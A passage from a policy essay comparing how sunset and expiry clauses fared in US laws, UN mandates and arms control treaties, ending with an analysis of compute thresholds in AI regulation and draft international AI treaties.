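| 30 September 2025 | Lapsed for six weeks; renewed on 12 November |
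| 30 January 2026 | Lapsed for several days; renewed on 3 February |
| 30 September 2026 | Extended to 11 December without a lapse |
| 11 December 2026 | Still awaiting renewal in late November |

Both lapses began during government shutdowns. Congress had no separate agreement on the cyber law, so it extended it through the spending bills it must pass to keep the government open. This made short extensions easy to obtain, but it also meant that a budget dispute unrelated to cybersecurity could end the protection.

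Nobody has shown that sharing fell sharply. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies might become less willing to share and that the market for some security services might collapse. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of companies that exchange such information, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share or existing ones from sharing more. His members had already committed to sharing, so he would be more likely to notice a drop among them than to hear from companies that never began. The government had also become a less useful partner, and its cybersecurity agency was sending fewer alerts, but he blamed that on staff and budget cuts.

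The main obstacle to a long renewal is Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He wants any long renewal to ban the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is about the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares the initials CISA with the 2015 law. Under Joe Biden, the agency tried to influence how platforms handled posts about Covid and the 2020 election. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the agency with the law. The Biden administration denied limiting free speech, and the Trump administration says it has cracked down on the work Paul objects to.

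Paul has resisted considerable pressure. The House's homeland security committee voted unanimously for a renewal to 2035, and Trump's own cyber officials want an extension without other changes. Last year Paul cancelled a committee meeting that Peters expected to take up the renewal. He has also objected to putting a long extension in the defence bill. According to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, only the House version of this year's bill contains a ten-year renewal. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the House provision, citing AI systems that can find and exploit software flaws at machine speed. On 23 November, Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reported that the law was still due to expire in 18 days.

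Paul will lose the chair in January because the Democrats won the midterm elections. Peters is retiring, but Maggie Hassan, the next most senior Democrat on the committee, co-sponsored his ten-year bill. As with Section 702, the side that expects to do better in the new Congress has a reason to accept another short extension.

Over more than a year of deadlines, Congress has moved the expiry date three times without revising the law's 2015 text. These short extensions have kept the protection mostly in place, but the law does not specifically address AI, and its definitions do not explicitly cover industrial control systems or home routers, which hackers now often attack. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but he would still like to add "distillation attacks", in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model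 on its answers. He suggests a medium-term renewal of the current text to give Congress time for a proper revision.

### Why almost nobody revived Section 215

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, let the FBI obtain a secret court order for business records and other "tangible things" relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. The National Security Agency (NSA) used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, as Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed in 2013. The section's expiry date then helped to bring about reform. The power lapsed at the start of June 2015, and within two days Congress passed a law that restored it but ended the bulk collection. Under the new law, phone companies would keep the records, and the NSA could request only those linked to particular suspects.

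The power lapsed at the next deadline, in March 2020, and this time the attempt to renew it failed. The House had passed a renewal bill four days before the lapse, and the Senate passed an amended version in May by 80 votes to 16. The Justice Department then objected to the Senate's added safeguards, and Trump, who was angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former campaign adviser, threatened a veto. Many progressive Democrats wanted stronger limits on the collection of Americans' browsing histories. House leaders cancelled the final vote.

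By then the surveillance agencies had little to lose, because the NSA had shut down its phone records programme in 2019 after technical problems caused it to receive records it had no right to collect. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, found that the programme cost $100 million over four years and only twice gave the FBI information it did not already have.

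The lapse did affect the FBI, which had also used Section 215 to obtain other records. But a savings clause let it keep using the power in investigations that had begun before the lapse, and in later ones about offences committed before it. This clause had no end date, and investigations of foreign spy services or terrorist groups can go on for many years. Section 702's clause, by contrast, protects approvals that last a year at most. For new cases the FBI still had grand jury subpoenas, administrative demands called national security letters, and an older, narrower power to obtain records from businesses such as hotels and car rental companies.

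A renewal would also have reopened the argument over whether to require a warrant for browsing histories. An amendment to do so had fallen one vote short in the Senate in May 2020. Supporters of surveillance would have had to risk new restrictions to bring back a power of modest value, and a few years later they had a far more important power, Section 702, to defend.

### Who could patch a lapsed treaty?

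The emergency power that kept export controls in force has no real counterpart between states. A president could order American companies to keep following the rules, but no executive has that authority over governments. The closest equivalent is the UN Security Council, which can impose binding obligations on every country when it finds a threat to peace. But if the United States and China let a treaty between them lapse because they could not agree, either could veto a replacement in the Council.

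Each government could still use its own law to hold its own companies to an expired limit. Domestically, this would be stronger than a political commitment because companies that broke the rule could face penalties, but the other government would have no right to complain if the rule was dropped. American emergency powers might not suit limits on AI training. IEEPA covers property in which a foreign country or person has an interest, and a training run by an American company on its own computers might involve no such interest. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorise tariffs, even though it lets a president regulate imports. Export licensing has a stronger legal basis under the act, but a president could not assume that IEEPA would replace any law that lapsed.

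Short extensions are the closest match to what treaty parties can do, since they can also postpone a treaty's end, but doing so repeatedly would be harder. Congress extended the cyber law for short periods in spending bills it needed to pass, even though Paul could block a ten-year renewal. Treaties have no equivalent of a spending bill, and a party to a two-party treaty can refuse a short extension as easily as a long one. Even a willing government may need its legislature's approval each time, as the United States would have for a second extension of New START. A treaty's drafters could let governments extend it for several short periods without ratifying each one, though every party would still have to agree.

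A treaty can also lapse quietly, as Section 215 did. The coffee agreement lapsed this way once its members no longer needed the quotas. The FBI could manage without Section 215 because it had other ways to get most of the same records. A state that loses a treaty limit on a rival's weapons can watch the rival by satellite and build more weapons of its own, but neither restores the limit.

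## What separates the renewals from the lapses

Similar expiry clauses have produced very different results. The table compares seventeen cases as they stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Type of clause | Who could block renewal | Who gained from a lapse | What stayed in force | Gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1936 | Continuation clause (Washington), end date (London) | Any party | Japan's navy | Submarine rules | Seven months for ship size; no end for total tonnage | Weaker treaty without Japan |
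| SALT I freeze, 1977 | End date | Either government | Neither | Matching promises until 1986 | 17 years | Next binding limits in 1994 |
| NPT, 1995 | Majority decision after 25 years | Only about half the members together | Few states, if any | Whole treaty | None | Permanent treaty |
| START I, 2009 | End date, extendable | Either government | Neither on the limits; Russia on inspections | Vague joint promise | 14 months | New treaty, less monitoring |
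| New START, 2021 | End date, one extension | Either president | Neither | Whole treaty | None | Five-year extension |
| New START, 2026 | End date, extension used up | Either government, or just over a third of the US Senate | United States, in its own view | Russian promise | Ten months so far | No talks |
| Arms embargo on Iran, 2020 | End date | Any permanent member | Iran, Russia, China | Other UN restrictions | Almost five years | Back through snapback, but disputed |
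| Resolution 2231 on Iran, 2025 | End date with snapback | Any permanent member | Iran | Older sanctions, in the Western view | None, in the Western view | Sanctions back three weeks before the date |
| Syria investigators, 2017 | End date | Any permanent member | Syria, Russia | Chemical weapons ban | 19 months until a new team started | Replacement outside the Council |
| North Korea experts, 2024 | Yearly end date | Any permanent member | North Korea, Russia | Sanctions | Under six months | Replacement outside the UN |
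| Iran experts, 2026 | End date | Any permanent member | Iran and its partners | Sanctions, in the Western view | Ten weeks so far | No replacement |
| Export law, 2001 | End date | Either chamber or the president | Nobody clearly | Same controls under emergency powers | 17 years | Permanent law |
| Section 215, 2015 | End date | Either chamber or the president | Opponents of bulk collection | Older investigations | Two days | Renewal with reforms |
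| Section 215, 2020 | End date | Either chamber or the president | Critics of the FBI | Older investigations | No end so far | No revival |
| Section 702, 2012–2024 | End date | Either chamber or the president | Privacy advocates | Whole law | None | Three long renewals |
| Section 702, 2026 | End date | Either chamber or the president | Privacy advocates | Collection until March 2027 | Almost six months so far | Still lapsed |
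| Cyber law, 2025–26 | End date | Either chamber or the president; in practice one committee chair | Nobody clearly | Sharing without legal protection | Six weeks, then several days | Short extensions |

The rule simply continued in only three of these cases. That proportion is a poor guide to expiry clauses in general, because lapses attract attention that routine renewals don't. The Security Council renewed the North Korea experts' mandate every year from 2010 to 2023, and listing each renewal separately would nearly double the table's length.

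The column on who gained is partly guesswork. Governments rarely publish what they expect from a lapse, so one has to infer it from what they say and do. It is easy to reason in a circle here, by concluding that a government expected to gain because it refused to renew a rule.

### When everyone would lose

A deadline should produce agreement if both sides would lose from a lapse. New START in 2021 and the NPT in 1995 fit this well. So do the lapses in which one party expected to do better without the rule, as Japan did in 1936 and Russia did when it cast its vetoes over Syria and North Korea.

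Shared losses did not prevent a lapse when the losses looked small or the dispute was about something else. Both governments wanted limits but still let the SALT freeze and START I lapse. The cyber law lapsed twice, although hardly anyone wanted its protections to end. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 because of a dispute over the choice of an intelligence chief, even though the two parties already had a compromise on the law itself.

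Most of the lapsed provisions were replaced or restored fairly soon. START I had a successor in force within 14 months, the cyber protections came back within weeks, and Congress restored Section 215 within two days in 2015. The main exceptions are the SALT freeze and the export law, whose gaps each lasted 17 years.

Renewal doesn't require that a lapse hurt everyone. Critics of Section 702 would have welcomed a lapse in 2012, 2018 and 2024, but they did not have the votes.

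### When one party can block

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) describes a debate in the first US Congress over whether a law on import duties should expire. Some members thought an end date unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry replied that, without an end date, the president or a single house could block the repeal. James Madison's proposal to include an end date won.

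Gerry's point also applies to treaties and UN mandates, where an expiry clause gives the veto to whoever wants the rule to end. The NPT avoided this by letting a majority decide whether to extend it, and the Syria investigation resumed in an organisation where Russia had no veto.

Veto power alone is still a poor predictor of lapse. Russia and the United States could each have refused to extend New START in 2021, but both agreed to it. Russia let fourteen renewals of the North Korea experts' mandate pass before it vetoed one. No single member of Congress had a formal veto over Section 702 or Section 215, yet both lapsed.

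Renewal was least likely when a party that could block it also expected to gain from a lapse. This was true of the naval treaties, the three UN monitoring bodies and, less certainly, New START in 2026. None of these rules has come back in its old form. It was also true of the arms embargo on Iran, but that did come back, at least in the Western view, because the snapback procedure restored it unless the Security Council voted otherwise, and a veto could block that vote. This combination does not explain the lapses of the SALT freeze, START I or the American laws.

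### When something carries on

A political commitment, a savings clause or an emergency power limits the damage from a lapse, but it can also make a replacement less urgent. The two 17-year gaps support this. Emergency powers kept most of the export controls in force, and political commitments covered about half of the gap between the SALT freeze and START I. The shortest gaps followed lapses that immediately removed something people relied on, such as companies' legal protection under the cyber law.

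Other cases point the opposite way. Very little of New START continued after it expired, yet no negotiations followed. The NPT's members decided its future on time, although the United States held that the treaty would have continued without a decision. Section 215's savings clause covered only older investigations, yet Congress has not renewed the power since it lapsed in 2020.

People sometimes keep following a rule that has no legal force. The article *After the sunset* argues that a temporary law can influence behaviour after it expires, including compliance that never depended on enforcement. American and Russian forces stayed near the old limits after both START treaties ended, though not necessarily out of habit.

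### When talks start early

Late talks seem to be an obvious cause of gaps between treaties. Negotiators gave themselves eight months to agree on a successor to START I and finished four months late. The parties held no negotiations on a successor to New START before it expired.

The naval powers began talks in October 1934, more than two years before their treaties ended, but Japan still left. The SALT negotiators had the full five years of the freeze and missed the deadline. In 2021, however, the United States and Russia needed only two weeks to extend New START, because the text already existed.

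Starting early seems to help mainly when the parties want a new text and broadly agree on what it should contain. It also leaves time for ratification.

### How common are fixed terms?

These cases are a tiny and unusual part of international law. Koremenos reports in *The Continent of International Law* that in 2013 alone, 500 new agreements entered into force and governments modified 248 others. In her random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations, most have a fixed term. The share is more than 80 percent for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones.

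Koremenos's sample contains 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004. In her reply to another scholar's study, she adds that many of the fixed-term agreements led to another agreement or a series of them. An end date is therefore often a normal part of long cooperation.

The sample is good evidence of how governments write agreements, but much weaker evidence of what happens when they reach their expiry dates, since "many" gives neither a renewal rate nor the length of any gaps. Patterns in the whole sample may also largely reflect deals on investment, finance and farm goods, whose end does not usually allow a rival to build more weapons. In an earlier version of the sample, which Koremenos (2009) describes in a working paper, 71 of 145 agreements were economic and only 25 concerned security.

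End dates also seem to go with faster negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that, in a random sample of agreements on several subjects, those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as fixed-term and other short-term agreements. Fearon's model predicts this, because governments have more reason to bargain hard over terms that will last longer. In the case of the NPT, governments were still bargaining over its duration six years after talks began, according to *The Continent of International Law*.

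The end date may not have caused all of the difference. Governments might bargain longest over the subjects they consider most important, and might also be more likely to make agreements on those subjects permanent. Renegotiating a short-term agreement several times can also use up the time it saved.

### Temporary laws and their renewals

Supporters of sunset clauses often say that they help opponents compromise. In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) cite earlier work on one US Congress that suggests bills with an end date are more likely to pass. They tested the idea on 1,639 American adults. Each participant read about a law on drug overdoses or on the health of people with Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poorer Americans. They randomly varied whether the law leaned left, right or neither way, and whether it had no end date, an ordinary one or one that depended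 on an evaluation of its results.

The end dates did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. The participants were members of the public judging invented health laws in 2019, so the result may not apply to legislators, let alone governments. But it does show that an end date can matter much more to one side than to the other.

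Critics worry that sunset clauses make bad laws too easy to pass. *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (McGarrity, Gulati and Williams, 2013) reports the view that the clauses are a "spoonful of sugar" for such legislation. This would matter less if legislators examined the law carefully when it was due to expire.

The British Parliament has sometimes given the renewal of counter-terrorism powers little scrutiny. According to the University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses*, only 13 members of the House of Commons attended the first debate on renewing control orders, which restricted the movements and contacts of terrorism suspects without a trial. Parliamentary procedure often limited such debates to an hour and a half. In 2003, when the House of Lords debated whether to renew the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects, only four members spoke, including the minister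 proposing the renewal. Britain's highest court later found that the detention powers breached the European Convention on Human Rights. However, PSA Parliaments' *Sunset clauses in anti-terrorism laws* (2016) reports that the Lords have twice defied a convention against voting down orders of this kind.

In Australia, an official reviewer was preparing a report on the intelligence agency's powers to question and detain people before Parliament decided whether to renew them. AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) predicted that politics would decide the renewal regardless of the report's findings. A timely renewal may therefore mean only that legislators gave the law little thought.

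Gersen is more optimistic. He argues that temporary laws suit newly recognised risks, because legislators can act quickly and decide on a permanent policy once they know more. His main example is the three-year programme that Congress created in 2002 to share insurers' losses from terrorism. He admits that companies may behave differently if they expect a law to end, so legislators may learn little about how a permanent version would work. Kysar (2011) doubts that end dates tend to give legislators better information or more flexibility.

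Gersen's study combines history, theory and that one detailed case, so it cannot show how often Congress renews temporary laws. He mentions two that came up for renewal at about the same time. Congress let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004, but in March 2006 it renewed most of the expiring parts of the Patriot Act after a three-month extension.

Sunset laws in the American states end government agencies or regulations unless legislators renew them. In a statistical study, *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt finds the most consistent gains from laws that apply to agencies, although the size of the gains varies between states. He concludes that sunset laws work best when legislators believe the threat of expiry and must actively choose to renew. The savings clause in Section 702 weakened that threat.

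### Permanent treaties that ended anyway

Arms control treaties without an end date can still fail, and at least four have ended or lost major members since 2002.

| Treaty | What it did | How it ended or shrank |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Limited American and Soviet missile defences | United States left in June 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, or INF (1987) | Banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | United States left in August 2019 |
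| Treaty on Open Skies (1992) | Allowed members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another | United States left in November 2020, Russia in December 2021; still in force among the rest |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990) | Limited tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy weapons | Russia suspended it in 2007 and left in November 2023; NATO members then suspended it |

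The United States had to give six months' notice before leaving each of the first three treaties, but it still left all three. George W. Bush wanted to build missile defences that the ABM Treaty prohibited. Donald Trump's administration accused Russia of deploying a missile that the INF Treaty banned, which Russia denied. Sixteen days after the INF Treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

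The two-party treaties without expiry dates lasted a long time. The ABM Treaty was in force for almost 30 years and the INF Treaty for 31, about twice as long as START I or New START. They may have lasted partly because neither government had to decide by a set date whether to renew them. If the INF Treaty had been limited to 15 years, it would have needed renewal in 2003, a year after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

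The conventions banning biological and chemical weapons, in force since 1975 and 1997, are also permanent. Nearly every country belongs to them, and none has withdrawn. Both apply the same prohibition to every member, as the London treaty's submarine rules did, and neither contains a ceiling that goes out of date as forces grow.

Koremenos warns against treating permanence as proof of a deep commitment. A government may accept a permanent treaty because the text is vague or requires little of it. The biological weapons convention is clear, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining. The chemical weapons convention requires much more, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stocks under inspection. Yet Syria used chemical weapons after joining and remained a member.

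### The selection problem

Governments tend to put end dates in treaties when they already expect circumstances to change or a fixed bargain to become unacceptable. If these treaties break down more often than permanent ones, as these examples might suggest, the cause may be the difficulty of the subject rather than the expiry clause.

Julian Nyarko found that US treaties approved by the Senate stay in force longer than executive agreements, which presidents conclude without the Senate's two-thirds vote. He took this as a sign that treaties are stronger commitments. In a related objection, Koremenos replied that he had ignored how long the parties meant each agreement to last. Of the 234 agreements in her sample, 76 involved the United States. Among these, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have an end date and to deal with uncertain conditions.

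The same difficulty affects comparisons between arms control and other fields. Coders for the 2009 working paper judged that 68 percent of the security agreements faced serious uncertainty about future conditions or how the agreement would work, compared with 43 percent of the human rights agreements. Ceilings on warheads were more likely from the start to need revision than a ban on poison gas. The parties to an arms treaty with an end date might also have signed no treaty at all if it had to be permanent, just as the coffee exporters probably could not have agreed on permanent quotas.

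Following a single clause through several dates can reduce the problem. The North Korea experts' mandate and Section 702 were each renewed at several deadlines and then lapsed. The type of clause had not changed, so the wording cannot explain the different outcomes. They differed because one side had changed how much it wanted the rule to continue, or what it wanted in return.

Another way to judge the effect of an expiry clause is to compare two parts of the same regime on the same date. In 2024 the North Korea experts lost their mandate, while the sanctions, which had no end date, stayed in force. The same governments held vetoes over both, so the clause made a large difference here.

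## Expiry and revision in AI compute rules and draft AI treaties

Governments already regulate some AI models by the compute used to train them, and several groups have proposed treaties that would ban training runs above a fixed number of FLOP. The drafters generally expected their numbers to become outdated, but they provided for reviews and revisions instead of end dates. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the two full treaty drafts described below give their thresholds an expiry date.

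### The European threshold

The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, current as of 27 July 2026. The Commission can also add a model that used less compute if its capabilities or impact are comparable.

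The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It sets no deadline and, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, has no formula for adjusting the number automatically.

According to the European Commission's *Article 97*, the Commission's power to change the threshold has a term of five years from 1 August 2024. It then continues for further five-year periods unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects at least three months before a period ends. Either can also revoke the power at any time. If the Commission changes the threshold, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. Amendments to the Act in July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, left this arrangement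 unchanged.

The AI Act's expiry clause therefore applies to the power to revise the compute threshold, not to the threshold itself. If Parliament or the Council blocked an extension, the threshold would stay in force at its last value, and changing it would require a new law. This would avoid a gap in regulation but leave regulators with an aging threshold. The automatic renewal resembles the "green light" design that governments discussed for the NPT in 1995.

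By July 2026 the Commission had not changed the threshold, despite pressure. A year earlier, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Researchers led by A. Erben recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically. In February 2026 the Commission included a review among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although dozens of models looked likely to pass the threshold within months.

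Other parts of the Act had dates attached, and European legislators acted on those in time. Its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit assessment, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that the Omnibus moved many of them to December 2027 or August 2028. The amendments were in force six days before the original deadline. The comparison is imperfect, because this was a start date and because revising the threshold is the Commission's job. The legislators also only postponed the rules, much as Congress kept postponing the expiry of the cyber law. Still, a duty to revise a number "when necessary", with no deadline, seems easy to put off.

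### American thresholds

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that the order left later revisions to the secretary of commerce. The 10²⁶ threshold applied until the secretary set other criteria, so it would have stayed in force if the secretary had done nothing, as under a continuation clause. The reporting requirement was based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law whose main powers were due to expire in September 2025.

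The threshold instead ended when Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden had signed it. An executive order can be short-lived even without an expiry clause, because the next president can revoke it.

The same number appeared in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls on AI chips and models that the Commerce Department issued a week before Biden left office. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025) warned that any fixed threshold would cover more models each year and noted that the department had the authority to adjust this one. In May the department announced that it would rescind the whole framework, even though the framework's legal basis, the 2018 export control law, is permanent.

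California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would initially have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and let a state agency change that figure. California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). It uses the same figure, as does New York's RAISE Act, signed that December. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update SB 53's definitions. The department cannot update them itself, so they may stay unchanged despite the annual review.

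An outdated compute threshold would do limited harm under SB 53, because the law does not restrict training. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks but do not have to meet any particular standard. If the threshold were too low, more companies would have to publish these documents than the legislature intended. An outdated threshold would matter more in a treaty that bans training above it.

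### Two treaty drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) both contain draft treaties written out article by article. Andrea Miotti worked at the AI company Conjecture. Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects human extinction if anyone uses today's methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

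| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ban above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Regulation or monitoring above | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| Duration | Not stated | Unlimited |
| Review conference | At least every year | Every three years |
| Who adjusts the threshold | An agency still to be negotiated | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |
| Notice of withdrawal | 6 months | 12 months |

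Miotti's draft has no article on duration, so under general treaty law it would continue until the parties agreed to end it. He expects the compute threshold to need lowering as algorithms improve, and the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it.

However, the draft does not explain how the parties would agree on a new threshold. It has no amendment article. It makes an international agency responsible for adjusting the threshold, but the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create that agency. Until the agency existed, the ordinary law on amending treaties would apply, and a lower threshold would bind only the countries that accepted it. The parties could hold the review every year without changing the threshold.

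The MIRI draft puts an Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, in charge of the agreement. A technical body tests the models that countries train within the limits and proposes changes to the thresholds. Either government can veto those changes. Every Council member must consent to amendments to the treaty itself. Other countries can suggest amendments and attend the review conferences, but they have no vote. The commentary notes that three years between review conferences may prove too long.

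Scher and colleagues see the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. But the rule also lets either government block a stricter limit. If training methods improve, an unchanged limit permits more capable models each year, so a government that wanted a looser treaty could get one by vetoing every revision. To slow these improvements, the draft would also ban research into better training methods, though its commentary accepts that some progress may be impossible to stop.

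### A thirty-day expiry clause

The MIRI draft contains one expiry clause that affects the threshold. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body can change the FLOP limits immediately. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it.

If the Council did nothing, the old threshold would apply again, so some limit would always be in force. But as with the UN's expert panels, a single government could end the measure by withholding its consent. Suppose researchers found a way to train a dangerous model with 10²³ FLOP, and the head of the technical body cut the limit accordingly. If China or the United States wanted to use the new method, it could withhold its consent and wait a month for the old limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to return.

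The draft also requires the two governments to jointly adopt the technical body's budget and appoint its head for a four-year term, renewable once. If they could not agree, the ban would remain in force while the body that monitors it lost its leadership or money. The UN sanctions on Iran and North Korea similarly outlasted the experts who monitored them. The approval of individual training runs is better protected against such disagreements, because any run above 10²² FLOP needs written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors. If either side refused to cooperate, the run could not go ahead and the rule would remain in place.

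### Leaving the MIRI agreement

Under the MIRI draft, a country that wanted to withdraw would have to declare that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk and give twelve months' notice. These terms follow older arms control treaties, but the draft goes well beyond them by requiring the country to hand over or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment during the notice period. If the country later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining parties could respond with sabotage or military force.

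A country determined to leave might keep its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that after North Korea left the NPT, sanctions did not stop its nuclear programme, and they suggest some technical safeguards. One is to build chips with hardware locks that let them run only while several governments approve their licences. If a country withdrew, the others could stop approving its licences and its chips would shut down.

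This would reverse the effect of the usual expiry clause. Under New START, a government could end the limits by not renewing them, whereas with such locks, a government that withheld approval would end the other side's ability to train. Each country would have a reason to keep the treaty in force, but would also have to trust its main rival not to shut down its AI industry over an unrelated dispute. It is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting that soon.

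### Where the drafters took their precedents from

The MIRI commentary cites three treaties as precedents for a numerical cap: the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, START I and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. All three had initial terms. The test ban treaty was to run for five years, then renew for further five-year periods unless a party gave notice. But the commentary's precedent for the agreement's duration is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is a permanent ban and has no numerical cap.

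The draft thus takes a kind of limit that governments have tended to make temporary and gives it the duration they have given to outright bans. This may still be the right choice. A warhead ceiling mainly divides military power between rivals, who will want to renegotiate as their strength changes. The MIRI limit is the same for everyone and is supposed to prevent a danger that all the parties share, which makes it more like a ban on poison gas. In practice, though, the countries with the most chips and the best laboratories would give up the most.

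### Other treaty proposals

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty", in which the parties' national AI safety institutes would set and revise the compute threshold. The institutes would test models above it, and governments would have to pause development of any model whose risks the institutes considered unacceptable. The recommendations don't specify a number, a duration, terms for amendment or withdrawal, or what would happen if the American and Chinese institutes disagreed about the threshold. Technical institutes could probably change the threshold faster than diplomats could, but a government that disliked the result might put pressure on its own institute.

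*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. Four would ban training above a compute threshold, and the other four deal mainly with verification. The bans start at 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft, 10²⁵ in a proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10²⁷ in a book-length essay by Anthony Aguirre and in *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti and others.

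Miotti's limit rose a thousandfold between the 2023 draft and the 2025 plan, although the draft had predicted that the threshold would have to fall. A likely reason is that ordinary commercial models had passed the old limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit in Miotti's draft. Industry growth pushes the proposed threshold up before a treaty exists, but once a treaty had stopped larger training runs, better algorithms would be a reason to lower it.

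### How low could a treaty go?

Lowering a threshold makes it harder to enforce, because a smaller data centre can exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot a site with about 10,000 H100s, a common type of Nvidia AI chip, mainly by its cooling equipment. At 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or a hotel. A hundred chips fit inside a 12-metre container. These figures come from a single open-source analysis of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

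Running at half its peak speed, a cluster of 1,000 H100s performs roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the starting limit in both drafts, in a little over three weeks. That limit is therefore already too low to police by satellite. If the parties cut it to 10²³, the hundred chips in the container could exceed it in the same time.

The MIRI draft therefore relies less on satellites than on sales records, inspections and a rule that any group of more than 16 H100s must be in a monitored facility. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips and monitoring known ones would remain feasible at lower thresholds. The weak point would be chips that a country had hidden before the treaty began. So even if the parties could always agree to lower the threshold, they might eventually be unable to verify it.

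### Dates or conditions?

Since at least March 2023, supporters of limits on AI training have disagreed about how long the limits should last. That month, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, replied in Time magazine that the moratorium should be indefinite and worldwide.

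Scher and colleagues take the same position in the MIRI draft. They think a halt might have to last decades, and they want barriers to withdrawal because they worry that if one country left to race towards superintelligence, others might follow. By that reasoning, an end date would be more dangerous than any single withdrawal because it would release every country on the same day.

Several proposals would instead end the ban when a condition is met. Miotti's draft would let the agency lift the moratorium once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others to prohibit the riskiest AI development until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. Such conditions avoid the main weakness of a fixed date, which is that it can arrive before the danger has lessened. Netanyahu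 made the same objection to the Iran deal.

If a ban lasts until a condition is met, somebody has to judge whether it has been met. Under the MIRI draft, lifting the ban would presumably take an amendment, which needs American and Chinese consent, so either government could keep the ban in force by refusing. A government that believed the danger had passed would have to persuade the other or withdraw.

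People who worry about outdated thresholds have often asked for more frequent revision. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, argue for revising thresholds as often as "every couple of months". A technical body might manage that, but governments could not if each change needed ratification.

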